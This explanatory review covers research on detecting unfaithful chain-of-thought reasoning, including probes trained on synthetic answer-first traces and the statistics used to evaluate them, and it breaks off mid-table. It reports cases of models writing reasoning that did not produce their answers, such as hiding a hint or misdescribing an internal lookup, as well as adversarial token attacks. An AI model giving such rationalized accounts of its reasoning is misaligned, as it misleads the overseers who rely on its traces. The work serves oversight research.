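# Training detectors of unfaithful reasoning on synthetic examples, and whether they transfer to organic rationalization

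## Unfaithful reasoning, probes and the shortage of labelled cases

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step reasoning that a large language model writes before its final answer. Some models write one because the user asks them to think step by step, and others because their training rewarded it. The steps often improve the answer, and many researchers treat them as a record of how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on CoT and estimated that 21.7% of them base a central claim on this interpretation. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

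A model can write reasoning that did not produce its answer. Researchers would like to detect such reasoning, but natural examples are scarce and hard to label, so they often train detectors on examples they make themselves. Surprisingly little research has examined whether these detectors also work on natural cases.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

Here, a trace is one written chain of thought together with its final answer. A trace is correct if the final answer is right, plausible if a human reader finds the reasoning convincing, and faithful if its stated steps produced the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

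A model's explanation of its reasoning can easily differ from the computation that produced its answer. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model while it solved sums like 36 + 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits. That method is valid, but the explanation leaves out the lookup.

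A trace can also be incorrect but faithful, as when a model makes a mistake, writes it down, and reaches a wrong answer because of it. A model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how often its traces are unfaithful. On a set of algebra problems in *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen-2.5-7B answered 88.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 75.3%, yet 26.0% of Qwen's traces were unfaithful, compared with 22.0% of Llama's.

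Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions:

- causal relevance: altering a step should be able to alter the answer;
- causal dependence: the answer should come from the steps and not from something else;
- completeness: the steps should leave out no critical cause;
- soundness: the steps should meet the normal standards of good reasoning.

They do not require a trace to record every internal computation. They treat soundness a bit awkwardly, saying it is not strictly required, since a model may really have reasoned badly, but then listing it among conditions that are jointly necessary. This matters little here, because causal dependence is the most important condition for what follows.

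Post-hoc rationalization is reasoning written to justify an answer that was already fixed. It is only one way for a trace to be unfaithful. Shen and colleagues also recognise "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

An invented problem illustrates the difference. A farm packs 7 boxes of 12 eggs and then breaks 5. How many whole eggs remain?

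- First trace: "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 eggs. Five broke, so 84 − 5 = 79. The answer is 79."
- Second trace: "There are 7 × 12 = 84 eggs. Taking away the 5 broken ones leaves 79. The answer is 79."

Suppose the model worked out the answer in the first trace from the question alone, while for the second trace the prompt supplied the number 79 and asked for steps leading to it. Suppose also that, given 81 instead, the model would have written equally fluent steps ending in 81, perhaps by miscounting the broken eggs. Then the 79 in the second trace came from the prompt, not from the arithmetic. Both traces are correct and plausible, but only the first is faithful.

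In that example, somebody asked for the rationalization. Rationalization is *organic* when it arises without a planted hint or an instruction to justify a given answer. For example, the model might recall 79 from a near-identical exercise in its training data and write the arithmetic afterwards. This is the kind an overseer would encounter in ordinary use.

### Why reading the trace does not settle the matter

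The two egg traces have different causes, but a reader sees only their words. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIFT* that a model's steps can be perfectly consistent with its answer even when a completely different computational path produced that answer.

Real pairs look much like the invented one. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B an algebra problem, and it chose the wrong option, E. When they added a hint pointing to the right option, B, the model wrote a locally coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second trace would have no reason to suspect that the reasoning was unfaithful.

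In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured something close to how much the text can reveal. They cut a model's reasoning off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. If the share jumps after a step, the step mattered. In one geometry problem the model wrote two very similar self-checks, one about the problem's setup and one about the coordinates of a point. The first had no effect, but the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

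Du and colleagues then trained a language model to identify the influential steps from the text. It did fairly well on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but recovered only a small fraction of the available signal on responses that ended in a right one. The influence of a step is not quite the same as the faithfulness of a trace, but the result suggests that text, though useful evidence, is seriously incomplete for traces that reach a right answer, which readers are least inclined to doubt.

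Researchers can estimate how often a model is unfaithful overall. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. But an overseer can't use these rates to tell whether a particular trace is unfaithful. For example, a doctor deciding whether to act on a recommendation has only one trace to read, and even the best of Young's models failed to acknowledge the hint in about one hint-driven answer in ten.

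So what she needs is a verdict on each single trace. Shen and colleagues write the task as a function

$$f:(q,\mathcal{C})\mapsto\{0,1\},$$

where $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{C}$ is the chain of thought, and the output is 1 if the chain is unfaithful. They are frank about the difficulty: the thing to compare $\mathcal{C}$ with, the model's internal reasoning, is unobservable.

### What a probe computes

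The function above takes only the question and the text as input. With an open-weight model, a detector can also use the numbers that the model computes while it processes the text. These numbers may carry information that the text lacks, though they are not a readable transcript of the model's reasoning.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each outputs 4,096 numbers per token.

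A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The usual kind is linear: it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. If $h_1,\dots,h_d$ are the activations, $w_1,\dots,w_d$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the probe's score is

$$P(\text{unfaithful}\mid h)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i h_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

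The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a total of 0 into 0.5, large positive totals into scores near 1 and large negative totals into scores near 0. For example, if a toy model has activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and the constant is −0.2, then the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. The score is about 0.65, which leans weakly towards "unfaithful".

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the language model's, so that traces labelled unfaithful score high and traces labelled faithful score low. Angdembay and colleagues feed each finished trace back through a model, take the activations at the last token, and fit a separate probe for every layer. Their probes are therefore trained on the model's representation of the completed trace, which may differ from its state while it was writing.

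Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, chose a linear classifier so that its performance would mainly reflect the input features rather than the classifier's power. A more powerful classifier might learn its own way of predicting the labels. But even a linear probe that works shows only that the information is present, and as Angdembay and colleagues note, the model need not use it.

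### Scoring a detector

The standard measure of such a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful trace a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one.

Suppose a probe scores two unfaithful traces at 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful trace. The trace at 0.9 beats all three faithful ones. The trace at 0.4 beats two and loses to the one at 0.6. The probe orders five pairs out of six correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie counts as half.)

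Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A value clearly below 0.5 means the detector ranks the traces backwards, so trusting it is worse than guessing. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be calculated without choosing a cut-off score. For the same reason, an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that 83% of the detector's verdicts would be right.

A model with 32 layers has 32 probes, one per layer, and the best of 32 noisy results will overstate the method's performance. One remedy is to report the layer-mean AUROC, the average over all layers, which avoids choosing a layer after seeing the results.

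With a small sample, a detector can also get a decent score by luck. A permutation test checks for this. The researcher randomly shuffles the labels among the traces, scores the detector again, and repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the run with the real labels, so a small p-value means that a score this good would rarely occur by chance.

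Angdembay and colleagues count the real run as one of the runs, which gives

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

for $B$ shuffles, of which $k$ match or beat the real score. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. When they report the best layer, they also take the best layer in every shuffled run, so that luck gets the same freedom to choose.

A probe can get a small p-value without having learned the intended distinction. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy at one layer and passed a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles, but differences in task format accounted for all of the separation. A probe for unfaithfulness could fail in the same way if the unfaithful examples share some feature besides being unfaithful.

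### Too few cases to learn from

The obvious plan is to collect organic rationalizations, label them, and train a probe on them. There are not enough.

The main human-annotated collection is FaithCoT-Bench, for which two experts labelled traces from four models by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no other benchmark has expert faithfulness labels for single traces. FaithCoT-Bench contains a few hundred unfaithful traces, but the exact number depends on the method of counting. Angdembay and colleagues count 340 among 1,303 labelled traces. The benchmark's separate yes-or-no label, which Wang and colleagues use, gives 382 out of 1,304, and the original paper's tally was 389 out of 1,183.

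Even fewer cases are available for probing, because two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are closed and outsiders cannot access their activations. That leaves 221 unfaithful traces from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. An ordinary probe works on only one model, because each model lays out its activations differently, so the 221 traces cannot be pooled into one training set. Only 26 of the Llama traces and 48 of the Qwen traces reach the right answer, which is the case where a reader has the least warning. Twenty-six examples are very few for fitting weights on 4,096 activations, even after the usual statistical compression.

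Not all of these cases are rationalizations. Shen and colleagues attribute 41.66% of their unfaithful cases to post-hoc reasoning and most of the rest to spurious chains.

Other collections do not fill the gap. *GRACE* (2026) has 437 human-annotated test traces, but its labels concern faithfulness to a supplied context, which is a different property. Wang and colleagues also use BonaFide, which has 889 unfaithful traces, but every question in it contains a planted misleading hint.

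More labelling would help, but it is slow. The FaithCoT-Bench experts went through three rounds of independent labelling, discussion and cross-checking, and discarded the cases they could not agree on. The resulting labels are still informed judgements based on visible signs, because the experts could not observe the model's internal reasoning.

Synthetic examples are far easier to produce. If a researcher gives the model an answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, the researcher already knows how to label the result. Planting hints is nearly as easy. Angdembay and colleagues ran their experiments on two 8 GB gaming graphics cards and produced 898 traces in which a hint changed the answer and the model never mentioned it. The benchmark's unfaithful traces number less than 40% of that total.

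However, such a label records how somebody made the trace, so a probe may learn to recognise signs of how the examples were made instead of rationalization. A good score on more examples made the same way cannot show which it has learned. Angdembay and colleagues have run the most direct test so far of whether a detector trained on synthetic examples recognises organic rationalization. Their study is one small preprint, and its human-labelled evidence is limited to those 221 unfaithful traces from two models.

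## Making unfaithful traces by giving the model the answer first

The easiest way to get a rationalization is to tell a model the answer to a problem and ask for reasoning that leads to it. This produces an answer-first trace. Angdembay and colleagues call this a common way to construct unfaithful reasoning, and they used it on maths problems to make training data for probes. The details of their method matter because the faithful and unfaithful traces should differ as little as possible except in faithfulness.

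### The recipe

Angdembay and colleagues took problems with known answers from two public datasets, AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), and gave them to a model under two different instructions.

The genuine traces, which serve as the faithful class, came from asking the model to solve the problem step by step and finish with a line of the form "Answer: X". Only traces with the right answer were kept.

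The answer-first traces came from the same model, which was told the right answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" leading to it. These traces serve as the unfaithful class.

In both cases, the model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which lets it sometimes pick a less likely token, and only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If the settings had differed between the two cases, one class might have had smoother or more repetitive prose, and a probe could have learned to detect that difference instead of unfaithfulness.

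Finally, they deleted the instruction before feeding each trace back into the model to record its activations, so the input held only the question, any answer options, and the model's written reasoning.

In an invented problem, a cinema sells 40 adult tickets at $9 and 25 child tickets at $6, then pays $110 to rent the film. How much money is left?

- Genuine trace: "Adult tickets bring in 40 × 9 = 360 dollars. Child tickets bring in 25 × 6 = 150. Together that is 510. After the 110 for the film, 400 is left. Answer: 400."
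- Answer-first trace: "To find what is left, we subtract the rental from the ticket income. The income is 40 × 9 + 25 × 6 = 510 dollars. Subtracting 110 gives 400, so the cinema has exactly 400 dollars left."

If the model had forgotten the rental in its own attempt and answered 510, the researchers would have discarded that trace. In the answer-first trace, the instruction supplied the number 400, but once the instruction is removed, the input contains no statement that the model was given the answer.

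Angdembay and colleagues repeated the procedure with seven open-weight models and got 81 to 277 traces per model. Their probes separated the two classes in all seven. The dataset is small, entirely mathematical, and from a single preprint.

### What the design controls

The faithful and unfaithful traces come from the same model, so a probe can't separate them by detecting which model wrote them. They also cover the same problems, because if the unfaithful traces came from harder problems, the probe might learn to detect difficulty instead of unfaithfulness.

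Matching the final answers is probably the most valuable control. In FaithCoT-Bench, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces end in a wrong answer, so a detector can do fairly well there just by flagging mistakes. A probe trained on the two cinema traces can't learn this shortcut because neither trace contains a mistake.

Deleting the instruction prevents the probe from detecting it directly. It also means the activations depend only on the question and the written trace, so anything the probe learns about how the trace was produced must be reflected in the trace's wording.

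The instructions for the two kinds of trace still differ. Angdembay and colleagues asked for "convincing" reasoning in only one of them, which might make the model write more like a textbook. In the instructions as printed, they asked for a closing "Answer: X" line only for genuine traces. The printed recipe has no step that removes this line, and the probe reads the activations at the very end of the trace. A classifier using only simple features of style did little better than guessing for five of the seven models, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out subtler differences.

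### What the label guarantees

When a trace is labeled "unfaithful" because someone gave the model the answer first, the model may still have relied on its own reasoning instead of the supplied answer.

The model might well have solved the problem without being given the answer. Because the two classes share problems, the researchers often have a genuine trace in which it did. When such a model has to write convincing steps from the cinema's ticket prices to 400, the easiest method may be to do the arithmetic. The instruction and the steps would then each have been enough to produce 400, so it's not clear that the trace is unfaithful.

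One could test this by supplying a wrong answer, such as 390. If the model invents a $10 booking fee to reach 390, its steps are following the supplied answer, but not if it calculates 400 and rejects 390. Angdembay and colleagues supplied only right answers in this part of their study, and when the answer is right, steps that follow it can be identical to steps that don't.

Models sometimes object to the answer they are given. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1-7B was given 16 as the answer to a question about three children with 9, 5 and 2 balloons. The researchers had inserted stray tokens into the question, and the model mistook one fragment for a fourth child with 2 balloons. It got 18, stopped, and remarked that this didn't match the given answer. This is only one example, and it comes from a model trained to reason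 at length, which may make it more likely to check. But it shows that giving a model the answer doesn't guarantee that the answer determines its reasoning steps.

In an answer-first trace, the model also does exactly what the user asked. A person who saw the whole exchange, including the instruction, wouldn't be misled about where the answer came from. The trace becomes misleading only after the researcher deletes the instruction. In organic rationalization, there is no instruction to delete, and the model presents the steps as the source of its answer without anyone having asked for a justification.

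The label still has some value, because an instruction to justify an answer surely produces more rationalization than an instruction to solve a problem. But it is a proxy, and some unknown share of the traces with this label may contain good derivations.

### Letting the model supply its own answer

The answer can also be the model's own prediction. Jiang and colleagues had models answer first and explain afterwards. They did this as part of MATCHA, a framework for measuring how fragile the reasoning is rather than for training a detector.

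Their reason for this order is that when a model reasons first, anything that damages the reasoning tends to damage the answer too. With the answer already written, they could disturb the reasoning separately. They inserted random tokens into the question, amounting to 20% of its length, and then used the model's gradients (which estimate how much each token affects the output) to replace some of them with more disruptive ones. The search maximised

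$$\mathcal{L}_{opt}=\mathcal{L}_c-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how far the reasoning has moved from the original, $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures how far the answer has moved, and $\lambda$ adjusts for their lengths. An attack succeeded if the answer stayed right while another language model judged the reasoning wrong.

Averaged over three datasets, the answer survived but the reasoning did not for between 3.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 13.7% (Llama-3-8B) of the questions that a model had originally answered correctly. For Llama, both answer and reasoning survived in 56.1% of cases, and the answer changed in the remaining 30% or so. The careful search added only a little to the effect of random tokens, which alone succeeded 10.0% of the time with Llama on GSM8K, against 14.7% for the full method.

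Jiang and colleagues say this supports their Decoupling Hypothesis, that correct answers often hide rationalizations with no causal link to the prediction. I think the design can't support that claim, since it separates the answer from the reasoning by construction. It shows that models can write bad explanations for correct answers they have already given, but not how often they do so when they reason first.

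When a model writes its answer before its steps, the steps can't have produced the answer, because the model writes from left to right. The supplied-answer recipe doesn't guarantee this. Even so, the model may have done the same calculation internally while writing the answer, in which case the later steps describe the computation accurately. Putting the answer first also causes a problem for training a detector, which could learn to identify these traces from the answer's position alone.

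A researcher who wanted rationalizations of correct answers to multi-step problems would also have to discard most of the attempts. Without reasoning first, the five open-weight models answered only 9.9% to 24.8% of the GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 70.9% to 85.0% on a set of one-step problems.

### Rationalizations as training data

Researchers were generating answer-first traces well before anyone wanted them as examples of unfaithfulness. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which improves a model by training it on its own reasoning. The model attempts problems, and the researchers keep the reasoning that reaches right answers. When the model fails, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning again, a step they call rationalization. They then remove the hint and train the model on both kinds of reasoning, as if it had produced all of it without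 help.

STaR makes the same deletion as Angdembay and colleagues, but for the opposite purpose, since it treats the resulting traces as examples to imitate. It also uses rationalization only on problems the model has just failed, so the model is less likely to have reached the answer by itself than in a recipe where the two classes use the same problems.

Peng and colleagues (2026) examined such training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. In reverse generation, a model receives questions paired with good answers and writes the missing reasoning. A second model, the student, then trains on that reasoning. This is a problem because the student will have to reason without the answer that the first model could see.

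They took 100,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, so an "answer" is usually a whole written response rather than a number like those in the maths problems above.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues use three measures of how strongly a trace is anchored to the answer. One is *lexical anchoring*, the overlap in wording between the trace and the answer after discounting words that already appear in the question.

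*Trajectory anchoring* captures how much the answer helps to predict the trace. A scoring model reads the trace up to some point and predicts the next token, once with the answer visible and once without. The entropy $H$ of a prediction is high when the model is unsure and low when it is confident. With question $Q$, answer $A$ and trace $R$, the measure is the average drop in entropy:

$$\mathcal{A}_{traj}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,R_{[:t]})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,A,R_{[:t]})\big)\Big].$$

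Suppose a trace has reached the words "so the plan would make a". Without the answer, the scoring model might split its probability evenly between "profit" and "loss", which gives an entropy of 1 bit. With the answer visible, it might put nearly all its probability on one word, with an entropy of 0.1 bits. The gap is 0.9 bits. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measure the gap at five points in each trace instead of at every token.

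*Probabilistic anchoring* runs in the other direction and captures how much the trace helps to predict the answer. If $\ell(a\mid c)$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer $a$ in context $c$, then

$$\mathcal{A}_{prob}=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(a\mid q,r)-\ell(a\mid q)}{-\ell(a\mid q)}\right).$$

If the answer costs 2 bits per token given only the question, and 1.5 bits once the trace is available, the score is 0.5/2 = 0.25. (Clipping just keeps the score between 0 and 1.)

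Seeing the answer strongly affects the trace a model writes. The trajectory score, multiplied by 100, averages 2.3 for traces written from the question alone and 31.5 for traces written with the answer visible under a neutral instruction. This is good evidence that a label recording access to the answer is informative. The gap would probably be smaller for the cinema problem, where both kinds of trace arrive at the same number. A chatbot query has many acceptable responses, so a trace written without the reference response may lead to a different one.

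### Why forbidding mention of the answer backfires

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to use the answer. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the model three times not to reveal or hint at the solution in its explanation. A harsher version adds that any leak will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". They compared both with the neutral prompt and with their own method, which has the model write an outline first. They scored how much the traces depended on the answer, rescaling the scores so that 0 is the average for traces written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four methods.

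| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The prohibition slightly reduced the wording that the traces shared with the answer, but it increased trajectory anchoring, meaning their dependence on the answer, by about a tenth.

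Peng and colleagues explain this with ironic process theory, the psychological idea that people trying not to think of a white bear must keep the bear in mind to avoid it. Similarly, a model that must not reveal an answer has to keep track of what would reveal it. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis. It predicts, for instance, that the model will attend more to the forbidden answer while writing. They leave testing this to future work.

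The effect is also small. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer instead of a smaller Qwen model, the trajectory score rose from 49.6 to 50.8 under the plain prohibition and to 50.4 under the threat.

An earlier form of the claim was stronger. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, states that suppression increases "entropic and probabilistic anchoring". Entropic anchoring was the predecessor of the trajectory measure:

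$$\mathcal{A}_{ent}=\sqrt{G_{\text{unif}}\cdot L_{\text{non-unif}}}.$$

$G_{\text{unif}}$ is high when the scoring model's uncertainty varies little over the whole trace, and $L_{\text{non-unif}}$ is high when that uncertainty jumps between neighbouring steps. The idea was that a rationalization explores little and keeps returning abruptly to its fixed conclusion.

Peng and colleagues have since dropped this measure. It describes only the shape of a finished trace and doesn't compare traces written with and without the answer. Its rank correlation with length was also high, at 0.72 after they adjusted for differences between methods. In a cleaner rerun, the plain prohibition scored 10.65 and the neutral prompt 10.88, so the apparent increase disappeared. Probabilistic anchoring didn't increase either, which leaves only the rise in trajectory anchoring.

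### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has the model follow an outline rather than aim at the answer. The model first writes the outline as about 6 to 12 numbered steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of an operation without its result. For the cinema problem, an outline might include "infer: add up the income from both kinds of ticket" and "infer: take off the rental", but neither 510 nor 400. The model then writes one paragraph of reasoning for each step.

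The answer stays visible throughout, so the outline can't guarantee that the reasoning is independent of the answer, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They show that a trace can reveal no more about the answer than what the outline reveals plus what the written-out reasoning reveals beyond the outline. A short, abstract outline limits the first amount. There is no useful limit on the second, because the answer can still influence the model as it writes out the reasoning, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

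The outline-first method does help by Peng and colleagues' measures. All three scores fall, and the share of traces that score low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rises from 38.0% under the neutral prompt to 54.8%. These shares depend on a threshold set at the median of the methods, so they don't measure the true proportion of honest derivations. Ratings from two language-model judges improved less. Claude Opus 4.6 rated how answer-driven the traces appeared, giving the neutral traces an average of 3.56 and the outline-first traces 3.45. Its average fell clearly, to 2.70, only when Peng and colleagues used a version of the method with a specially trained writer.

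The effects on students are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before training, 33.3% after training on neutral reverse-generated traces, and 40.0% after training on outline-first ones. Peng and colleagues note that the training data lacked comparable mathematics, which could explain much of the fall. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two kinds of traces is two problems.

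A smaller experiment separates the factors better. Student models trained on 16,000 examples scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat queries, when the writer had produced the reasoning without the answer, and 44.0 when the reasoning was neutral and reverse-generated. With a different writer, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. So access to the answer made the traces somewhat worse as training material.

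The trajectory measure may be the most useful part of this work for someone building a detector, because it could help sort answer-first traces by how much they depend on the supplied answer. Probabilistic anchoring would be little help with maths problems, since a genuine solution that ends in 400 makes 400 just as easy to predict as a rationalization does. Trajectory anchoring would need a baseline, because knowing the result makes the last few tokens of any solution easier to predict. Genuine traces of the same problems, which the recipe already produces, could provide that baseline. Angdembay and colleagues instead put every answer-first trace in the unfaithful class, whatever the model did with the answer.

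## Training a probe on answer-first traces

Angdembay and colleagues' probes separated genuine from answer-first traces in all seven models, but how well they did so depends a good deal on the measure used.

### From a trace to a score

They fed each finished trace back through the model that wrote it and kept each layer's activations only at the final position, which holds the chat format's special token for the end of the model's turn. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations at this position can depend on the whole trace. The token is the same for every trace, so any differences in its activations come from the text before it.

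A probe that reads a trace at only one point may miss how the reasoning developed. Wang and colleagues found that their detector, which follows internal information over the course of the reasoning, did better than probes that read only the middle or last token. They concluded that the trajectory captures faithfulness better than a single reading does. However, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a probe that read Gemma-2-9B at three positions around a disturbed reasoning step, and leaving positions out changed its results by at most 1.8 percentage points. Those positions were close together, so the result provides little evidence about what a probe misses by reading only the end of a trace.

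Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer but supplied only 229 traces. With more activations than traces, a linear probe can almost always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. So Angdembay and colleagues compressed the activations before training.

They first standardized each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this, a few activations with very large values would dominate what follows. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of activations along which the traces vary most, and kept the top 50. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, which is the linear probe described earlier, to those 50 numbers. If $\mu$ and $s$ hold the means and standard deviations, and $V$ holds the PCA weights, the whole calculation is

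$$z=V^{\top}\Big(\frac{h-\mu}{s}\Big),\qquad P(\text{answer-first}\mid h)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{50}w_j z_j\Big).$$

Training on the labels therefore fits 51 parameters instead of 4,097. But PCA ignores the labels. It keeps the 50 directions in which traces vary most, whether or not they relate to rationalization, so it could discard a faint but real sign of rationalization.

### Testing on unseen traces

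A probe's score on its own training traces means little, so Angdembay and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the traces into five parts, trained the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set.

Related examples should stay on the same side of a train-test split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes trained on many activations from each chain of thought. Activations from one chain resemble each other, so a probe could score well on a test activation by memorizing others from the same chain. The researchers prevented this by keeping all activations from the same question in the same fold.

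With answer-first traces, the leak would probably work in the opposite direction. The genuine and answer-first traces of the cinema problem share their subject and numbers but have opposite labels. A probe that learned from the genuine trace to associate cinema tickets with "genuine" would tend to misclassify the answer-first one. Splitting the pair between the training and test sets could therefore make the probe look worse than it is. Angdembay and colleagues' more careful evaluation, described below, avoids this by grouping the traces by problem. The effect may be small, since ignoring the groups in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* changed the results by at most 2 percentage points.

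### Why the best layer looks too good

Picking the best layer can inflate a probe's score. If the labels were meaningless and each layer's AUROC were an independent random draw with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 32 layers would average about 0.60. The inflation is smaller in practice because each layer builds on the one before, so the layers are not independent, but it doesn't go away.

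Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed that this kind of selection can make a classifier look much better than it is. They simulated data sets of 40 samples with 6,000 features each and no difference between the two classes. For each data set, they tried many settings of a classifier and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. When the classifier was a support vector machine, that error was below 30% in 38% of the data sets, even though the same classifiers did no better than guessing on new samples.

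Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a bound on the inflation. They study a different question, whether separate neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways, but researchers there also search over layers and report the best match. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now describe the mean and spread of the scores when there is no real relationship, then

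$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]\le \mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, but this raises the second term by only about 4%. Most of the damage comes from searching at all. It can be serious: after Gröger and colleagues corrected for depth and for the width of the networks, much of the similarity that earlier work had reported on global measures disappeared.

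The permutation test described earlier corrects for this if the researcher also takes the best layer in every shuffled run. With $A_\ell(y)$ for the cross-validated AUROC at layer $\ell$ with labels $y$, and $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(B)}$ for the shuffled labels, the calculation is

$$T_{\text{obs}}=\max_\ell A_\ell(y),\qquad T_b=\max_\ell A_\ell(y^{(b)}),\qquad p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

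For example, suppose probes on a toy model's three layers have AUROCs of 0.62, 0.74 and 0.70, so $T_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.74. Four shuffles give best scores of 0.61, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.63. One of the four beats 0.74, so $p = (1+1)/(4+1) = 0.4$. If the 0.76 came from the third layer and the second layer scored below 0.74 in that shuffle, a researcher who compared the second layer's AUROC only with its own shuffled scores would have reported $p = 0.2$.

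Angdembay and colleagues took this correction from brain imaging, where researchers face the same problem when they test thousands of small regions at once, and they cite *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), a paper on software for these tests, notes that the method is less likely to miss real effects than traditional corrections such as Bonferroni's, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This matters here because neighbouring layers are so similar that testing 32 of them doesn't give 32 independent chances of a false positive.

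Preserving this similarity requires using the same label shuffle at every layer. If a probe scores well by chance on shuffled labels at layer 14, a probe at layer 15 probably will too. Separate shuffles would create more independent chances of a high score than there really are, making the test too strict. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes a protein model, uses the same shuffle throughout for a related reason. It also shuffles labels only within each protein, so that each keeps its share of positive labels. For answer-first traces, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among traces of the same problem.

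*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why the 1 belongs in the numerator. Without it, a researcher with 200 shuffles would report $p=0$ when no shuffle matched the real score, and $p=0.005$ when one did. If the labels were meaningless, one of these two results would occur in 2 cases out of 201, so the researcher would claim significance at the 0.005 level almost twice as often as that level allows.

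A permutation test corrects the p-value but leaves the score inflated. To estimate the score fairly, researchers need *nested* cross-validation, in which they set some traces aside, choose the layer by cross-validation on the others, and then score the traces they set aside. Varma and Simon found that nesting removed most of the bias in their simulations. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) follows the same principle in a search for demographic information at 1,089 locations in a language model, taking its headline figures from held-out data rather than from the best location found.

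### Results in seven models

Angdembay and colleagues report two scores for each model. For the "held-out" score, they trained on 70% of the traces and tested on the rest, but they had chosen the layer using all of the traces, so the test set had some influence on that choice. The "nested" score averages ten splits, grouped by problem, with the layer chosen from the training traces alone. The surface baseline is the style classifier mentioned earlier.

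| Model | Traces | Held-out AUROC | Nested AUROC | Surface baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 277 | 0.809 | 0.772 | 0.545 | 0.005 |
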